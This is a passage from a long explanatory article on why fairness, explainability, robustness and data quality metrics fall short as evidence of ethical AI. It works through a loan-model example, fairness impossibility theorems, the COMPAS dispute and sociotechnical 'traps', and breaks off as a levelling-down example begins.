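# The limits of fairness, explainability and robustness metrics in AI ethics

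## What do technical ethics metrics measure, and why are they said to be incomplete?

AI ethics is the study of how people should build and use artificial intelligence, and what they owe to those it affects. Companies and government agencies often cite technical metrics to show that an AI system is ethically acceptable. These metrics are numbers computed from a system's data, model or outputs and offered as evidence of an ethical property. Four common kinds are fairness, explainability, robustness and data quality metrics. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), introduces a government testing framework that requires testers to consider fairness, explainability and robustness, among other qualities.

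Critics argue that a system can score well on all of these metrics and still damage things that matter more to the people it affects. They usually mention wellbeing (how well a person's life goes for that person), autonomy (a person's capacity and opportunity to form and act on their own reasons and values) and dignity (each person's standing as someone others may not treat merely as a means or an object).

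### Four tests of one loan model

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying a loan, and approves those whose estimate is high enough. The figures below are invented.

Fairness metrics compare how a system treats different groups. If a bank's model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 420 of 1,000 from another, the approval rates are 60% and 42%, and the second is 0.70 of the first. Researchers call this ratio disparate impact. A common rule of thumb requires at least 0.80, so the model fails. Other fairness metrics compare errors instead of approvals, and a model that fails this test may pass those.

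Explainability concerns why the model gave the output it did. The explanation is usually post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces it after the model has given its output. One such method, Shapley values, comes from game theory. It takes the gap between an applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs. If the average predicted chance of repayment is 80% and this applicant's is 60%, the method might attribute minus 15 points to existing debt, minus 8 to a short time in the current job and plus 3 to income. One way to evaluate such an explanation is the fidelity score, one of the hundreds of measures collected in *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025). The tester hides the inputs that the explanation marks as influential and records how far the model's performance drops. A large drop suggests that those inputs did drive the predictions.

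Robustness is the stability of a system's behaviour when its inputs or conditions change within a stated range. AI Verify, a testing toolkit from Singapore, compares a model's accuracy on the original data and on deliberately altered data, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*. The bank's model might be right 88% of the time on real applications and 79% after a tester has slightly changed the figures in them.

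Data quality is the simplest of the four. Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from AI Verify Process Checklist* (2024) reproduces AI Verify's checklist, which includes an item on how well the values in a dataset match the true characteristics of what they describe. If the bank compared 500 recorded incomes with the payslips on file and 470 matched, the accuracy would be 94%.

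The bank can compute every one of these numbers without speaking to a single applicant.

### How principles became numbers

AI ethics principles came before the metrics. Governments, companies and research institutes have published more than 80 sets of AI ethics guidelines since 2016, according to a count cited in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou et al., 2026). The guidelines largely agree on transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy, but they seldom contain instructions that a programmer could follow.

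Toolkits filled some of that gap. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) lists toolkits ranging from open-source code that LinkedIn and Google wrote for developers to a set of activities that the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington and its partners created for community groups. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) reports that IBM's AI Fairness 360, which developers and researchers use heavily, contains 70 fairness metrics and 10 techniques for reducing bias.

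Audits and certificates came next. AI Verify is a good example because its published documents show which principles are assessed with technical tests and which are not. Singapore's regulators launched it as a pilot in May 2022, released it as open-source software in June 2023 and extended the framework to generative AI in May 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* sets out eleven principles, including human agency and oversight (nine checks) and inclusive growth, societal and environmental wellbeing (six). The ready-made report templates contain technical tests for only three of the eleven, namely fairness, explainability and robustness. For the rest, including human agency and wellbeing, a company works through a checklist and supplies evidence such as an internal policy document.

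*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 major guidelines and found that privacy, fairness and accountability each appeared in about 80% of them. Engineers had already built technical fixes for these values, or could build them. Hagendorff wrote that values such as accountability, explainability, privacy, justice, robustness and safety "are most easily operationalized mathematically", and so people tend to implement them as technical solutions. The guidelines mostly treated an AI system as an isolated object for experts to optimise, with little attention to the relationships around it.

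Hagendorff based this observation on reading guidelines, with some well-known toolkits as illustrations, and did not count tools. The sample also leaned towards Western documents and excluded any not in English. The paper's table complicates the observation a little, because 16 of the 22 guidelines discussed the common good, sustainability or wellbeing, as many as discussed transparency and more than the 10 that discussed explainability. Only 7 discussed human autonomy. The guideline writers did consider wellbeing, at least, so its omission happened somewhere between the guidelines and the software.

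Later surveys of tools mostly support Hagendorff. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) compares 33 principles with the available open-source tools and lists autonomy, accountability and sustainability among those with no tool. Lu, Zhu and colleagues write in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* that the field's effort is concentrated on "mathematics-amenable ethical principles, such as fairness". Papademas and colleagues analysed the 938 tools that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, had catalogued by July 2025, and found that the tools most often addressed transparency, fairness and robustness.

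The 2019 review *From What to How* found the widest choice of tools in post-hoc explanation, whereas Papademas and colleagues found few tools whose stated aim was explainability. The most likely reason for the difference is labelling, since the OECD classifies transparency and explainability separately and the boundary between them is vague.

### What 791 measures cover

Rismani and colleagues published a much more detailed count in October 2025. They took eleven ethical principles from an earlier synthesis of guidelines and searched the computing literature for peer-reviewed papers that proposed or applied a measure of any of them. They screened 1,618 papers, read 593 in full and kept 257, in which they found 791 separate measures.

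Fairness accounts for 46.4% of the measures, transparency for 21.1%, privacy for 14.2% and trust for 10.6%. The other seven principles (freedom and autonomy, dignity, beneficence, non-maleficence, solidarity, sustainability and responsibility) share 79 measures, about 10% of the total. A principle with many measures isn't necessarily well covered, because some of the 367 fairness measures exist because researchers disagree about what fairness is, and one excellent measure would serve a principle better than fifty poor ones. Even so, 79 measures are few for seven principles.

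The measures also cluster around particular parts of a system. More than half (57.3%) assess the model and 42.6% its outputs, with some overlap, while only a quarter assess how users interact with those outputs. The skew is stronger for fairness, where 87.5% of measures assess the model or its outputs. Every measure of dignity, solidarity or autonomy concerns the interaction with users. One example is a questionnaire that asks people whether they felt an AI system had treated them as less than fully human. Recruiting and surveying people is slower and more expensive than running a script on a test set, which may explain part of the imbalance.

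Two further findings matter more for interpreting a good score. Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that stated one discussed where the threshold should lie. The loan model's approval ratio of 0.70 fails the 0.80 rule, but no comparable rule exists for its fall in accuracy from 88% to 79%. Someone has to decide how large a fall is tolerable for lending before that figure can be used to judge the model.

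Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which anyone had empirically traced a measurement of a component, such as a dataset or a model, to a harm that users later experienced. Their example is the HONEST score, which measures the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content, but not how that content affects readers. This lack of evidence does not show that such measures fail to predict harm. A low approval ratio may well predict real hardship among the applicants whom the bank turns away, but nobody in the 257 papers had followed such people to find out, and none of the papers discussed using its measures for long-term monitoring.

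The study has several limits, some of them stated in the paper. The database search stopped in August 2023 and collection closed in February 2024, so the count misses most of the measures devised since then for chatbots and AI agents. The study covers only computing research, so it probably understates work on dignity and autonomy, because psychologists and social scientists publish elsewhere. It also excludes physical systems such as self-driving cars. Sorting measures by principle and by type of harm took judgement, and the companion paper, *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025), gives slightly lower shares (45.0% for fairness). Robustness and data quality are not among the eleven principles, so the review gives no share for these two of the four families. Finally, the review counts the measures researchers have published,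 and the range that companies use could be even narrower.

### When a number misses its concept

A measure can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a case that Human Rights Watch reported from Universal Credit, the British benefits system. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid in a one-month window that began when the person applied. If someone received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall inside one window. The system would then count £2,000 as the monthly wage and reduce the benefit. A data quality check that compared recorded payments with actual ones would have passed, because each payment was real and the amounts were right.

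That was a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. A construct is something people can't observe directly and must infer from what they can observe. The idea of construct validity comes from psychological testing, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is "always a matter of degree" and that several kinds of evidence bear on it. These include whether the measure covers everything relevant in the concept, whether it agrees with other sound measures of the same concept (convergent validity), and whether it accidentally tracks a different concept (a failure of discriminant validity).

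Fairness is harder to measure than income because people hold different and sometimes incompatible ideas of what it is. Two critics of the bank's approval ratio might share an idea of fairness but disagree about how to compute it, or they might want different things from a lender. Jacobs and Wallach argue that published disputes over fairness definitions are really disagreements about values, expressed mathematically, and that researchers should debate them openly as such.

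### The completeness claim and three objections to it

Suppose the bank now repairs its model. The approval ratio rises to 0.95, the explanations earn high fidelity scores, accuracy holds up under altered inputs and the records are correct. The completeness claim is that good scores on fairness, explainability, robustness and data quality are enough to make a system ethically acceptable, so the bank's model would now qualify. Critics reject this claim for three reasons, which call for different remedies.

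One objection, about validity, is that a metric may fail to capture even the value it is meant to measure, so that a good fairness score is poor evidence of fairness. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide quite direct evidence of this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule) and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models alike. One of them was BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark. A typical item describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong, and the correct answer is that the passage does not settle it. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that is merely bad at reasoning. The rankings on BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with those on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by an average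 of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, this score is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

They also concede that their analysis does not control for general ability, which raises a model's scores on many benchmarks at once. This weakens the conclusion that BBQ accuracy measures reasoning, but it does little to support using BBQ accuracy as a measure of bias. Their broader finding, that safety benchmarks with the same label often give inconsistent results, is a less serious criticism, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that need not vary together.

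Technical metrics are said to be incomplete partly because of how they define what they measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that only 38% of the safety benchmarks it reviews ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, regulation or societal standard. It also describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which a set of prompts represents an abstract idea such as harm, and a numerical score represents the model's responses to those prompts. Better measurement could address much of this objection.

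The second objection is that even metrics that measure their own values perfectly may leave other values out. Wenzel, Kaufman and Dabbish (2023), in *Beyond Fairness*, argue that researchers rely too heavily on fairness at the expense of other values, in part because fairness is so easy to express in equations. Equal error rates across groups is already close to a formula, unlike care for someone's suffering. They cite earlier work on voice assistants, in which equal error rates could still lead to different mental health outcomes across racial groups. Being misheard can affect someone differently if they have a history of being treated as hard to understand. Their proposed list of further values comes from moral foundations theory, which describes what people moralise about, including loyalty and authority. They acknowledge that the theory is no guide to what anyone ought to value, so the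 list shows that people hold values besides fairness but doesn't establish which of them should be considered. More metrics might answer this objection, if the missing values can be measured at all.

The remaining objection is that none of the four tests assesses the purpose the bank has chosen for the loan model. If the loans carried ruinous fees, and the model's job were to find the applicants most likely to keep paying them, it could still find such people at equal rates in every group, with faithful explanations, stable accuracy and flawless records. Improving those scores would not fix the problem, which is the bank's purpose for the model. Certification tends to come too late to catch this. Papademas and colleagues found that the 24 trust marks in the OECD catalogue focused mostly on validating and monitoring systems, and much less on planning and design, when someone decides what to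 build.

Few authors, if any, state outright that the metrics are complete. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) presents its toolkit as a way to verify a system's claimed performance, which is a much weaker claim. Hagendorff wrote that the guidelines seem to treat accountability, privacy and fairness as "minimal requirements", and meeting a minimum is not necessarily sufficient. Doubt about evaluation is, if anything, normal among researchers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reports that about three quarters of the AI ethics papers analysed, and a similar share of the AI safety papers, include the theme that safety claims need sound evidence before they can be relied on. This is only indirect evidence about the completeness claim, because someone can doubt particular evaluations and still think that a good enough set would suffice. The claim is easier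 to find as a working assumption in decisions to build, buy or approve a system once its scores look good than as a stated position.

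## Can a system be fair by every measure at once?

A system usually can't be fair by every measure at once. When two groups differ in how often they have the property a model predicts, and the model makes mistakes, several popular fairness metrics cannot all be equal across the groups. The proof takes a few lines and nobody seriously disputes it, but people disagree about whether all of those metrics have much to do with fairness, and what a bank or a court should do when the metrics conflict.

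### The confusion matrix

Suppose the bank's model now flags every applicant whose estimated risk of default is above a cut-off, and the bank refuses them. Each applicant either would default or would repay, and the model either flags them or doesn't. Statisticians call a table that counts the four combinations a confusion matrix. The one below covers two invented groups of 1,000 applicants. Half of group A would default and a fifth of group B, and these shares are the groups' base rates. (A real bank could not fill in the whole table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

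| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, flagged (true positives) | 300 | 120 |
| Would default, not flagged (false negatives) | 200 | 80 |
| Would repay, flagged (false positives) | 200 | 80 |
| Would repay, not flagged (true negatives) | 300 | 720 |

Most group fairness metrics are ratios of these counts.

| Rate | Meaning here | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | share of all applicants whom the model flags | 50% | 20% |
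| False positive rate (FPR) | share of would-be repayers whom the model flags | 40% | 10% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | share of would-be defaulters whom the model misses | 40% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | share of flagged applicants who would default | 60% | 60% |

Statistical parity requires equal flagging rates across groups, equalized odds requires equal false positive and false negative rates, and predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values. This model satisfies predictive parity because a flag is right 60% of the time in either group. It fails statistical parity, and it fails equalized odds because an applicant who would have repaid is four times as likely to be refused in group A as in group B.

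Calibration applies to risk scores instead of yes-or-no flags. If the model gives some applicants a 30% risk of default, 30% of those applicants in each group should default. Calibration and predictive parity are closely related, but Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given cut-off. For instance, the flagged members of one group might mostly have scores around 90%, and those of the other around 55%.

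Two other approaches don't compare group rates. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires that similar people receive similar predictions, so someone must first decide what counts as similar for the task. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same result if they had belonged to a different group and everything that depends on group membership had changed with it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) discusses university admissions, where an applicant's race may have affected their schooling and therefore their test scores. A causal definition of fairness can require that this effect make no difference to who gets in. Testing for this requires a causal model of how race affects schooling, which the confusion matrix cannot provide.

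### Why the false positive rates had to differ

The gap between 40% and 10% follows from the other numbers. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN of them would default, and the model catches all but the share it misses:

true positives = pN × (1 − FNR)

Since PPV is the share of flags that are right, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one. At a PPV of 0.6 that is two wrong flags for every three right ones. So:

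false positives = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who would repay gives the false positive rate, and N cancels:

**FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)**

Chouldechova used this identity to show that a tool with equal predictive values cannot also have equal error rates when base rates differ. The identity gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.40 for group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.10 for group B. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the fourfold gap comes entirely from the base rates.

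The bank could still equalise the false positive rates by giving up something else. If it lowered group A's rate to 10% and kept PPV at 0.6, the false negative rate in that group would have to be 85%, so the model would catch only 75 of the 500 defaulters. Or it could leave group A alone and raise group B's rate to 40%. With the false negative rate unchanged, the model would then wrongly flag 320 of group B's good applicants instead of 80, and only 27% of flags in group B would be correct. This would harm group B without helping anyone in group A, which critics call levelling down.

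### The impossibility theorem

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a matching result for scores. A score can satisfy three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The first condition is calibration within groups, described above. The second, balance for the negative class, requires that people without the property (here, those who would repay) have the same average score in each group. The third, balance for the positive class, requires the same of people with the property.

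The proof is easy to follow with the bank's two groups. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of people who would default. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's scores add up to its number of defaulters (if 100 people have a score of 0.3, then 30 of them default), so the group's average score equals its base rate:

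(1 − p)x + py = p

For group A, where p is 0.5, this simplifies to x + y = 1. For group B, where p is 0.2, it becomes 4x + y = 1. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Every repayer therefore has a score of 0 and every defaulter a score of 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and many values of x and y would work. The bank could then give everyone the same score, though that wouldn't help it decide whom to lend to.

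In *The Impossibility of "Fairness"*, Miconi (2017) extended the result to a wider range of statistics and noted that it also applies to human predictors. The bank therefore can't avoid the problem by handing the decision back to a loan officer.

Even a perfect predictor violates statistical parity when base rates differ. If the base rates are 50% in group A and 20% in group B, it would flag exactly those proportions. Chouldechova thought the criterion suited hiring and admissions, where an employer or college may want or need to accept equal proportions of each group, but saw little case for using it to predict crime.

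Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend which condition to give up. Organisations have had to choose for themselves, as Amsterdam did when it built a model to screen welfare applications.

### COMPAS

These theorems came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American courts. It was made by a company then called Northpointe and scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, based on a questionnaire that does not ask about race. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, matched them to later criminal records and counted anyone with a score of 5 or more as higher risk. The base rates below follow from its published counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

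| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on COMPAS's false positive and false negative rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe defended COMPAS by pointing out that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both races. It called the unequal errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. Flores and colleagues, who also criticised ProPublica's report, found that COMPAS was calibrated.

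Northpointe was right that some imbalance in the errors was mathematically unavoidable. The identity requires it when predictive values are similar and base rates are 51% and 39%. Critics also objected that ProPublica had set the cut-off too low, but Chouldechova still found significant imbalance at a higher one.

The imbalance can do harm even though it was unavoidable. Chouldechova calculated the effect of a court giving a longer penalty to everyone labelled high risk. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalty would differ between the races by the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, if a high-risk label added 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would receive about 2.6 months more, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend.

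*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the two-year dataset contained too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also affected the predictive values but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates. So the predictive values in the table, 63% and 59%, are less trustworthy than the error rates on which ProPublica based its complaint.

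The base rates also have a construct validity problem. ProPublica, following Northpointe's own definition, counted people as reoffenders if they were arrested again, and arrests depend on the police as well as on the person. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) cites a 1976 Supreme Court case about drink-driving statistics. Justice Brennan observed in that case that "reckless" young men ended up in the arrest figures while young women were "chivalrously escorted home". If policing explains part of the gap between 51% and 39%, part of the conflict between the metrics comes from bad data.

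Adjusting the data until the base rates match doesn't solve that problem, however. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The usual metrics then appeared to show parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers measured it with data from audit studies, which typically send employers matched applications that differ only in a trait such as race.

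### How large does the conflict have to be?

A system that cannot satisfy every fairness measure exactly may still come close. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. But "nearly" can allow considerable leeway in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on real datasets in which researchers allowed a small disparity on each metric and found many models that were approximately fair by several supposedly incompatible standards.

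Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give what seems to me the most useful account of why.

 Their identity applies to any risk score that is calibrated for the population as a whole:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group shares

Imbalance is the gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the gap between the groups' outcomes among people with the same score. Both are averages that give more weight to gaps where there are many people and both groups are well represented. Mean squared error measures how far the scores were from the actual outcomes. The last term is one group's share of the people with the outcome, minus its share of the people without it. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

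In the bank example, 60% of the 700 flagged applicants would default, as would 21.5% of the 1,300 others. Using those two rates as the scores gives a mean squared error of 0.194. Group A makes up 71% of the defaulters and 38% of the repayers, a difference of 0.33, so the budget is 0.194 × 0.33, or about 0.064. Imbalance among the repayers accounts for 0.018 of it. The remaining 0.046 is miscalibration among the approved applicants, 40% of whom default in group A and only 10% in group B. The equal PPV does not reveal this second gap, because PPV covers only the people whom the model flags.

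An adjustment that leaves the model's accuracy unchanged can only convert one kind of unfairness into another, and one that lowers accuracy increases total unfairness. In experiments on benchmark data, Elzayn and Goldin found that many fairness interventions mostly made such conversions. Better predictions shrink the total, so accuracy and fairness are less opposed than people often assume. The paper acknowledges that the sum is signed, so large gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. A small total is therefore weak evidence that each group is doing well. The identity also takes the base rates as given, and a bank may be unable to get the information it needs to improve its predictions.

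Other researchers have looked for weaker conditions that can be satisfied together. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose Spanning, a condition that follows from calibration. Unlike calibration, it is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. Elzayn and Goldin also cite Reich and Vijaykumar, who showed that a score can be calibrated within groups while the yes-or-no decisions based on it have equal error rates across groups, if the designer enforces the two conditions at different stages.

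*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) also finds that approximate fairness is possible, with a loss of predictive power that grows with the gap in base rates, but its conclusion about checklists is more pessimistic. Its main theorem is that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair. Roughly, each criterion tests for one kind of difference between two groups' data, and a finite list always leaves other kinds untested. Certification in this sense is a very demanding standard, and a short list might still catch the differences that matter for a particular loan or job.

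*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that even the choice between measuring a disparity as a difference or as a ratio can affect how large it looks. False positive rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point, but the first is double the second.

### Do all of these criteria matter?

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that nearly all of the conflicting criteria have little to do with fairness, which would make the theorem less troubling. In his thought experiment, each person is randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. A predictor reads the label, uses that number as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No other method could be expected to do as well, and the room plays no part in the prediction.

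Suppose each person has a coin labelled with its chance of heads, and a predictor forecasts heads whenever the label is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in exactly those proportions, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive values are 75% and 60%. The errors differ because the labels in room B are closer to 0.5. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden lists, the predictor satisfies only calibration. Since it treats nobody unfairly because of their room, Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

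Hedden limits the argument to predictions and leaves open whether the decisions based on them are fair. Hedden also accepts that violating one of the ten criteria may still be evidence that something is wrong, and that calibration alone may not be enough for fairness.

Several replies focus on the coins. *People are not coins* (2022) argues that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. A coin's label describes that person's own coin, whereas a bank judges an applicant by how similar people have behaved. Rooms A and B also have no history of disadvantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* summarises Lazar and Stone's argument that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. The same entry discusses Grant's point that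 a poor person who would repay a loan may find it hard to prove this, because so much of the available evidence about them reflects their poverty.

Defenders of calibration usually say that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. Hu disputes this in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024). Everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose that both men and women with a score of 30% default 30% of the time, but that women under 25 with the same score default 45% of the time. The score is calibrated by sex but misleading about a 22-year-old woman. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every group she belongs to. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that violating calibration is unfair in some settings but not in others, so one example of either kind proves little about other settings.

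Hedden's example establishes that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. It is much weaker as a defence of COMPAS, because race, unlike a randomly assigned room, affects how people live and what the police record about them.

Beigang suggests another way to resolve the conflict between fairness measures, which is to compare only people who are alike in every respect except race. This requires separating race from everything that goes with it, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that anyone can. They argue that if society steers men towards mathematics, a hiring model that rewards a mathematics degree is already responding to sex.

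### Belief and action

Hellman comes close to reversing Hedden's ranking. Equal predictive value helps people decide what to believe about someone with a given score, but fairness usually concerns how they treat that person. In one of Hellman's examples, a bat gets into a house where a baby is sleeping. The doctor thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies but recommends the injections anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. The juror's belief is the same in both trials, but the right verdict differs because the consequences of a mistake differ.

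Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which reflects how a decision-maker weighs one kind of mistake against the other. In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate is 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half the false negative rate for white defendants. The tool's users seem to have been more willing to risk jailing a harmless person if that person was Black.

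It may only look that way, because base rates also affect the ratio. In the bank's example, the ratio is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, although the model misses the same share of defaulters in both groups and its flags are equally reliable. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as grounds for suspicion, not as unfair in themselves. They may indicate biased data, or a tool that compounds an earlier injustice. Hellman recommends making the tool more accurate, which fits with Elzayn and Goldin's later result. One way is to let race determine which other facts the tool considers. For instance, unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants. Hellman argues that American law is less of an obstacle to this than designers tend to assume.

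So the two positions are closer than they first appear, since Hedden also accepts that unequal errors can be evidence of a problem. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone can judge a prediction's fairness without knowing how it will be used. The use clearly matters to the people being scored. If a court used COMPAS to offer people help instead of detaining them, a false positive would mean unneeded help, and Black defendants would have much less reason to object to receiving more false positives.

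### Changing the decision instead

Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that even a perfect risk tool, which would satisfy both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's, would still lead to a larger share of Black defendants being jailed before trial, because past and present discrimination has left them at higher risk of reoffending. People who argue over metrics treat both that risk and the use of jail in response to it as fixed.

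Green proposes three steps. The first is to ask whether the difference between the groups reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the ordinary metrics are appropriate. Otherwise, the second step is to look for reforms. Governments can reduce the difference before any decision is made, for example through education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which Green cites as reducing crime. They can also make a high-risk label less damaging after the decision. Some American jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending, according to a source that Green cites. Others offer support to high-risk defendants. The third step is to ask whether an algorithm would help, and the answer may be a different algorithm, such as one that speeds up the clearing of old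 criminal records.

This is good advice for a legislature, and the pretrial example shows that there are often more choices than "release" and "detain". Hedden suggests something similar with an analogy. If a congestion charge is hard on poor drivers, a city might do better to keep the charge and cut their income tax than to complicate the charge with exemptions.

But Green's title is a little too optimistic. The mathematical conflict remains as long as base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, and Green's reforms mostly reduce how much it matters. Closing the gap in base rates could take decades, and judges have to decide cases in the meantime. Lowering the stakes works faster, but it can bring the conflict back in another form. If a county replaced detention with support but could fund only 500 places, the serious mistake would be to overlook someone who needed one, and the county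 would again have to decide how to divide its mistakes between the groups.

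## What can a satisfied fairness metric still leave out?

Even when an organisation meets its chosen fairness target exactly, the people it judges may still have good reason to complain. The metric usually describes a model's outputs, but how people are treated also depends on who acts on those outputs. The organisation may also have met the target by making some people worse off, or compared groups so broad that the averages hid the worst treatment.

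### Five errors of abstraction

Programmers often use abstraction, which means treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring whatever surrounds it. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that abstraction misleads fairness researchers, because fairness is a property of a whole court or hiring process and not of the software inside it. The paper describes five resulting errors, or "traps".

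Designers fall into the framing trap when their model leaves out part of the system whose fairness they want to guarantee. Suppose a risk tool recommends detaining 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two racial groups. If judges overrule it for 10 of the 30 in one group and 2 of the 30 in the other, they detain 20 defendants in the first group and 28 in the second. The court's decisions then violate statistical parity even though the tool's recommendations satisfy it.

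The portability trap is reusing a fairness method in a setting it doesn't suit. When an employer screens CVs, wrongly passing a weak one wastes an hour on an interview, while wrongly rejecting a good one ends the applicant's chances of getting the job. A method that equalises the rate of wrongful rejections across groups may therefore suit CV screening, but it would be a poor choice for pretrial detention, where the worst mistake is to jail someone harmless.

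The formalism trap is treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. For example, the 80% rule for approval ratios comes from American employment guidance, where a low ratio only starts the inquiry. Software that computes the ratio therefore performs only the first step. The employer can then reply that its test is related to the job, and the worker can answer that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less.

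Designers can also fall into the ripple effect trap, overlooking how a tool changes the people around it. Judges sentence offenders for several purposes, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution. A risk score covers only the risk of reoffending, and judges may start to give more weight to preventing it because the score puts a number on that risk. Finally, in the solutionism trap, designers start from the technology and never ask whether anyone needs it. A court worried about missed hearings might buy a tool that predicts who will miss them, when text-message reminders would do more good.

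Selbst and colleagues support their claims with examples but do not measure how often the errors occur. The framing trap is also partly an argument for measuring something else, since a court can compute the same metrics on its judges' decisions. They advise modeling more of the setting, and accept that a tool that fits one court closely will be harder to use in another.

Researchers still define fairness mainly by results. In *Fairness Across Fields*, Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 papers from the human sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness as results distributed without discrimination, and 19 of them also required an impartial, consistent and respectful process. The human-sciences papers paid more attention to history and power. This contrast partly reflects the selection criteria, which favoured human-sciences papers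 on algorithms' social effects and critiques of engineers' methods.

### Parity by making people worse off

If a metric measures only the gap between two groups, an organisation can improve its score by levelling down, which means treating the better-treated group worse. The bank, for example, could refuse more good applicants from that group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates levelling down with a model that selects patients for lung cancer checks. In the invented figures below, 100 people in each group will develop the disease.

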